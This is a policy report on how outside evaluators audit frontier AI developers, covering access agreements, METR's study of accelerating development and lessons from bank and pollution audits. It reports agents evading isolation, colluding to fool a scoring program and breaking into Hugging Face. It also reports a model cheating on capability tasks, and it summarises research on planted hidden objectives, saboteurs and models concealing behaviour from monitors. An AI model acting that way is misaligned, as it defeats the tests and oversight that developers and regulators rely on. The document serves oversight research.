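Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, and AL2 for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. They suggest AL3 when the release decision depends on the results, as it does for the developer with three weeks to go.

Evaluators are also limited by time. If each run takes two hours and an evaluator can do 20 at once, 3,000 runs take twelve and a half days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators still typically get days rather than weeks, while the top level of their scale is more than 20 working days. With little time, an evaluator can't write tests for the particular model or find out whether a surprising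 result comes from a bug in the test. As a result, the model can look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Work inside companies has lasted longer: three weeks for the review of OpenAI's monitoring, 11 weeks for a METR study at Anthropic, and a planned four months for Apollo at OpenAI. None of these had to finish by a launch date, which allows better work but makes it harder to influence a particular launch. At the pace of OpenAI's recent launches, an assessor could start a four-month assessment with one model and report after its successor had gone on sale.

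Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, based on how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

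Current audits are better at finding what a cooperative company has overlooked than at finding what a dishonest one conceals. An auditor who never hears about an internal model can't rule out that it exists. Even an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a company assessed an internal model in January and retrained it in February, the finding would lapse in February, provided that somebody told the auditor about the retraining.

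### From the September pledges to contracts

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR black-box access, meaning it could query the model remotely, along with the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers could not tell whether the staff had changed anything.

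Both companies made further promises after the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

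The companies then had to negotiate terms, and publication was the hardest part. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters report, explains that this was difficult because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how risky a model is. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

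Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly. METR is alone in the top tier, which adds access like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that its staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from a few excluded categories.

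OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo has published its terms in enough detail to compare them with those of the summer pilot and of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | OpenAI's summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and duration | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, 21 July to 11 August | Six researchers, announced 15 October | Six researchers for four months, announced 16 November |
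| Systems and records | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, test results and monitoring systems. OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff can share information freely outside the excluded categories | Staff on an approved list. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anybody else |
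| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | A broad summary. OpenAI received the full 61 pages | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports. What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
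| Disputes | The evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own | METR can say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and how redactions limit its conclusions |

OpenAI's other three agreements cover narrower questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using intermediate versions of the model, samples of its behaviour in training, and monitoring records. METR has also reached an agreement, so far only preliminary, to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

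Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help fix undesired behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make a model safer, but it gives outsiders little check on the company, because Goodfire mainly reports to the people whose decisions are in question.

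### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

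Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and gave them access, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of late September, and didn't mention the pledge.

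OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

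OpenAI has reason to be careful. Charnock and colleagues note that anyone who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

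Concern for secrets explains the limits on code and architecture better than the limits on conversation. OpenAI's approved list might well include the engineer who saw the agent borrow a password, but for a study of training incentives it would probably leave out her colleague in sales, who knows about the hospital's plans. If he approached Apollo himself, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI would then know that he talks to evaluators, and it had recently dismissed three researchers after disputes about outside contacts. Allowing assessors to ask for more names doesn't solve this, because they don't know whom to ask for.

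The rule on publishing employees' statements is better justified, because one employee may be wrong or have a grudge. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers know that something is in dispute. But if the engineer says that managers knew about the password and decided to go ahead, Apollo may find no document that proves it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

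In October, METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. Anthropic's terms come much closer to this than OpenAI's terms for Apollo. Neither company's terms give METR or Apollo any say over a release.

### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's development

METR's 11-week study at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn from long access and how much of it they can tell the public. The study was about recursive self-improvement, in which a developer's AI helps build a better model, which then helps build the next one sooner. This would leave less and less time to check each model before the company relies on it.

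Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

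From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Its main measure was an index that Anthropic compiles from many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

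METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and that were better than anything it had released. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change in the pace, but the internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

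METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in Rodriguez's account they couldn't explain why it lasted.

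Employees' own estimates were much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A programmer who finishes her code in an hour may still wait three days for an experiment to run. An overseer with only the poll or only the public models would have been badly misled.

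The estimate of a twofold acceleration has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also report some disagreement within METR's team. METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, published the study on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic planned to go public.

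Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80 per cent. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. The evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert might have reached a different figure.

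Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could amount to "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is hard to dismiss, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, instructions for accelerating it are dangerous too. But withholding those details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided any particular redaction.

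McCandlish also said the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR might have been able to publish more under the October terms, which limit redaction to narrow categories. How much more depends on what those categories cover, and Anthropic has named computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

### Whether any decision changed

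METR's result doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the study as her colleagues' work, thought it looked as if the company had. But under Rodriguez's wording, only acceleration caused by AI counts. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then on a simple reading AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold and also decides whether it has crossed it.

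In his post, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands, along with new steps to strengthen its safety and security, but he announced no change to a training run, a release or the internal use of a model. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while METR was still collecting its data, so the study's conclusions can't have prompted his call. The study made public something important that only Anthropic had known, but there is no evidence so far that it changed what Anthropic does.

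Outside reviewers have had some effect on smaller matters. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, although neither has verified this. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models posed no catastrophic risk through automated research. METR found the argument inadequately supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. In both cases the reviewers persuaded the company to repair something without much disruption to its plans. Closing a hole in a monitoring system takes some engineers' time. No outside evaluator is known to have made a developer stop a training run, which can mean losing its lead over its rivals.

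### Examiners stationed in banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, measures how close supervision affects banks, using records of how American bank supervisors spend their time.

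Supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would mislead. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser avoided this problem by using the fact that the Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. A medium-sized bank may therefore get more supervision in a district of small banks than a very similar bank gets in a district with several giants. When the researchers matched such banks, those among the largest in their district held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but didn't grow more slowly or make less profit.

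This is encouraging for the hope that outsiders can restrain a company without crippling it. But supervision is mandatory for all the banks in the study, which compares those that get more of it with those that get less. The study measures supervisors' time, so it can't show how much difference it makes for an examiner to work inside the bank. Nobody could repeat it for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and no similar ones to match them with.

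Bank examiners also have many more people and much more experience to draw on. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with what the company produces. Examiners also know what they are looking for, because banks have been making bad loans for centuries and there are long records of how often borrowers default. No such record exists for AI agents that work against their developer.

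The most important difference is legal power. A bank can't choose its supervisor or send the examiners home, and supervisors can order it to change its practices. This power doesn't guarantee they will act in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. But examiners can influence a bank without publishing anything, so keeping their findings confidential does little to reduce their influence. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. It can try to persuade the company privately or pressure it publicly, and redactions weaken the public pressure.

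To reduce that drawback, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Under this arrangement, a regulator could have examined the evidence behind METR's figure of 80 per cent without Anthropic's rivals seeing it.

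## What can be established about a system its developer does not fully understand

An auditor who could read every record at an AI developer wouldn't find a document that states what its model is trying to do, because engineers don't write an objective into the model. They write programs that score its attempts at tasks, and training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise its scores. The auditor can inspect the programs and the numbers, but she can't read directly from either what the model has learned to pursue.

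Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever the program it has repaired passes a set of tests. An agent that has learned to repair programs and one that has learned to make tests pass by any available means will score equally well, as long as an honest repair is the easiest way to pass during training. They behave differently only when they can't repair a program, in which case the first reports failure and the second tampers with the tests. The agent may also have learned something its developer never considered, such as writing whatever it expects a reviewer to like.

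### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Nobody can check an auditor's answer if nobody knows what the model has learned, so researchers plant an objective themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). In a common training method, a second model, called a reward model, scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws.

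The model then exploited other flaws that it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, although the training had rewarded only particular cases. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit this when questioned.

Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. According to Techzine, the methods that worked were interpreting the model's internal activity, manipulating prompts and analysing the training data.

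This supports the case for deep access only weakly, because one team failed without it and may have been unlucky. The three successful teams all had both the internals and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs more. The data probably also helped more than it would in a real audit, because it included documents about the flaws the model exploited. A developer whose model picks up an unwanted aim by accident has no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas the auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is.

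### Automated auditors

A team can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly, and described them in July 2025. Techzine reports that combining the work of several agents exposed up to 42 per cent of hidden traits. Another agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that this agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

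A larger test gave less encouraging results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used four combinations of training methods to plant 14 behaviours in an open model, producing 56 models to audit. An automated auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which uses a helper model to write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue. On the models that hid their behaviour best, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

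Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. Even with full access, an auditor still has to think of the right question. One planted behaviour was to write code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem. A tool that reads the model's internals picked up signs of competitive programming, a useful clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. None of the internal tools helped uncover this, but prompting the model to write the user's side of a conversation did. It generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the auditor worked out the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

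A clean result from such an audit is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and her method finds such aims 22 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. With the best tool, which finds them 58 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 4.5 per cent.

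The success rates may be out of date. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as their auditor, and they expect more capable agents to use the tools better. But they warn that behaviour planted by a short burst of training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually. In a real audit, there would also be nobody to confirm which of the ten guesses was right.

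Human auditors working with an agent have done better on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person and an automated auditor together identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. However, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. Two harmless models are also too few to show much about how often the method raises false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

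### One model, three measurements

A regulator could assess only a model's abilities and leave aside its goals, which seem harder to measure. But abilities are also hard to measure if the model cheats on tests.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

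| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But finding a hidden answer takes skill, and someone worried about break-ins would want to count that skill. Leaving out the attempts avoids the choice but also removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

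A hypothetical law requiring four weeks of outside testing for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method but cover it under the other two. The law would therefore have to define cheating and specify who looks for it and how to score it. It would also have to standardize the wording of the tasks, because METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats.

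The standard method would also create a bad incentive. It gives a lower horizon to a model that cheats more, so that model could escape the extra testing that an equally able but better-behaved model would get. A developer whose model scored just below the limit for extra testing would then have a reason not to train the cheating away.

The law could instead assume that a model is above the limit unless its developer shows otherwise. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, but it might cover every frontier model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. The computing thresholds in the American and European laws avoid these problems because a developer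 can count operations without knowing how its model behaves, but the count therefore reveals little about that behaviour.

By November 2026, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Results on the new tasks also depend heavily on the type of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

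OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. This suggests a time horizon of around two to four hours for such work, well below METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Success also varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Legislators who set a single threshold would have to choose which tasks to measure, and that choice could determine which models the law covers.

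METR doesn't present its tests as proof that a model is safe or complies with a rule. It had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model in September. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or establish whether the model had particular alignment properties.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

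After an incident, investigators have an advantage over testers because they can study what a model actually did. Outsiders had this chance after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test, and a mistake in the test made many of their tasks impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, worked together to look for ways to fool the program that would score them, and broke into Hugging Face in the process.

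OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how their planned two days at OpenAI became six, over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, they had transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the main message board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have depended on a much smaller sample that the company had selected.

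The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. If the average was two million, one person working full-time would need more than 60 years to read them all. The researchers therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could.

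These AI assistants were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of records that didn't exist. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to pass off a malicious change as harmless but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the break-in, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it lied to them. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but without AI they couldn't have done the work in the time they had.

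The researchers still established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, many after recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created. As far as the researchers could tell, these were all small experiments. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

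Knowing exactly what a developer measures doesn't tell an overseer what its system will do to score well. The agents had worked out early on how to generate the answers the test required, but they didn't just submit them, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. An auditor who had read the scoring program beforehand would have had no reason to expect the attack, since the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them.

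Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits on their investigation. They estimate that their transcripts cover slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. They couldn't question the internal research model that supplied about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. OpenAI also removed some of the background on how it had trained and used that model. The researchers say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

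The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A regulator would need to know all three to decide what the company must change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

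### Checking the developer's process instead

An auditor who can't verify a system may still be able to verify how the developer built, tested and supervised it. The break-in is good evidence for this approach, because some of the faults behind it had nothing to do with the agents' aims. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a system that let them see one another's activity. OpenAI later said in a presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An auditor who arrived in June and asked whether the isolation worked, and what the company did when agents got round it, might have prevented the attack without any theory of the agents' aims. These questions are easier to think of afterwards, though, and a June auditor would have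 had many other systems to check.

Knowing how a developer trained and monitored a model also helps an overseer interpret the model's behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct, because OpenAI had noticed it, reported it to METR, and avoided training the model on its written reasoning. Training that punishes suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

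GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test of staying within scope could reflect better behaviour or better concealment. Running the same test again wouldn't distinguish the two, but training records might. If the developer had penalised every sign of overreach that its monitors found, the score would be weaker evidence of good behaviour. METR has proposed that outsiders examine a developer's internal incidents along with whether training hides evidence of worse problems.

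Checking a developer's process is useful only to the extent that following the process leads to the intended result. AI has no record comparable to banking's long history of bad loans, so nobody knows whether a given amount of monitoring or a given training method produces a model without unwanted aims. A developer could follow every step of an approved procedure and still release a model with unwanted aims.

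An overseer could build up part of such a record by testing the procedure on planted faults, as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. The overseer would prepare a mixture of harmless models and models with hidden aims, and give them to the developer's audit team without saying which were which. It would learn how often the team finds the fault and how often it raises a false alarm, and would not need to understand the team's methods. Choosing the faults would be the difficult part. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the average success rate was 51 per cent for models trained in one way and 22 per cent for models trained in another. Whoever prepared the test models could therefore largely decide whether a developer passed, and aims that arise by accident might be harder to find than any planted ones.

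METR also proposes a check that requires no judgment about the model's aims, which is to ask whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm if they tried. The auditor assumes that the agents are hostile and tests whether the monitoring and restrictions would stop them, as METR and Redwood Research did when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring system during the summer. This is probably the most useful question for an overseer today because an outsider can test the answer. But the people playing the hostile agent must be at least as good at evading the monitors as the model is. If the model has become better at it than they are, or held back when the developer measured its skill, the system can pass the test and still fail to stop the model.

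## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

The people who play the hostile agent must also be willing to report that the monitoring failed. Their firm may hesitate if the developer chose it, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for another ten years, but would lose it by reporting a serious fault. Reporting the fault would then cost the firm $10 million. If the firm lied and somebody exposed the false report, it would lose its licence and $50 million of future profits. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is $2.5 million, so the firm makes more money by lying. Reporting the fault would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 20 per cent.

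This calculation ignores conscience and professional pride, which may keep many auditors honest. A field experiment in India measured how often pollution auditors filed false reports under such incentives, and what happened when the incentives changed.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its smoke and waste water. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports.

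Hardly anybody trusted the audit results. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, and the factories went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator ignored them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices they charged, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

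Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, these factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers checked a sample of them towards the end.

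Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke and that 73 per cent were just below it. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

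Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The fall came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very high readings in the comparison group increase it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

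The trial can't show which reform mattered most, because the factories received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped independently, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the payments. The researchers also think the reforms depend on one another. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more work, and an auditor whose measurements weren't repeated could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the factory.

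Repeating a measurement is easier for AI than for smoke in one respect. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later. This would expose an auditor who had invented results or left out bad ones, but it would expose one who had chosen easy tests only if the second team wrote its own. Many findings about AI developers are also matters of judgement, so a regulator that wanted to pay auditors for accuracy would need cases with known answers, such as models with planted faults.

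### Licensed private regulators

Gujarat required factories to buy audits but rarely checked the audits themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market in which the government would continually check the sellers. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations at the time, so both had ties to companies that the scheme would cover.

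In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants. For frontier AI, this could be a maximum rate at which agents break into other people's systems. Companies and nonprofits then apply for licences as private regulators by showing that their methods can achieve the result. One regulator might scan a developer's logs with its own software, while another might limit what agents can reach. Every developer must sign a contract with a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the developer and can fine it. The government measures the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

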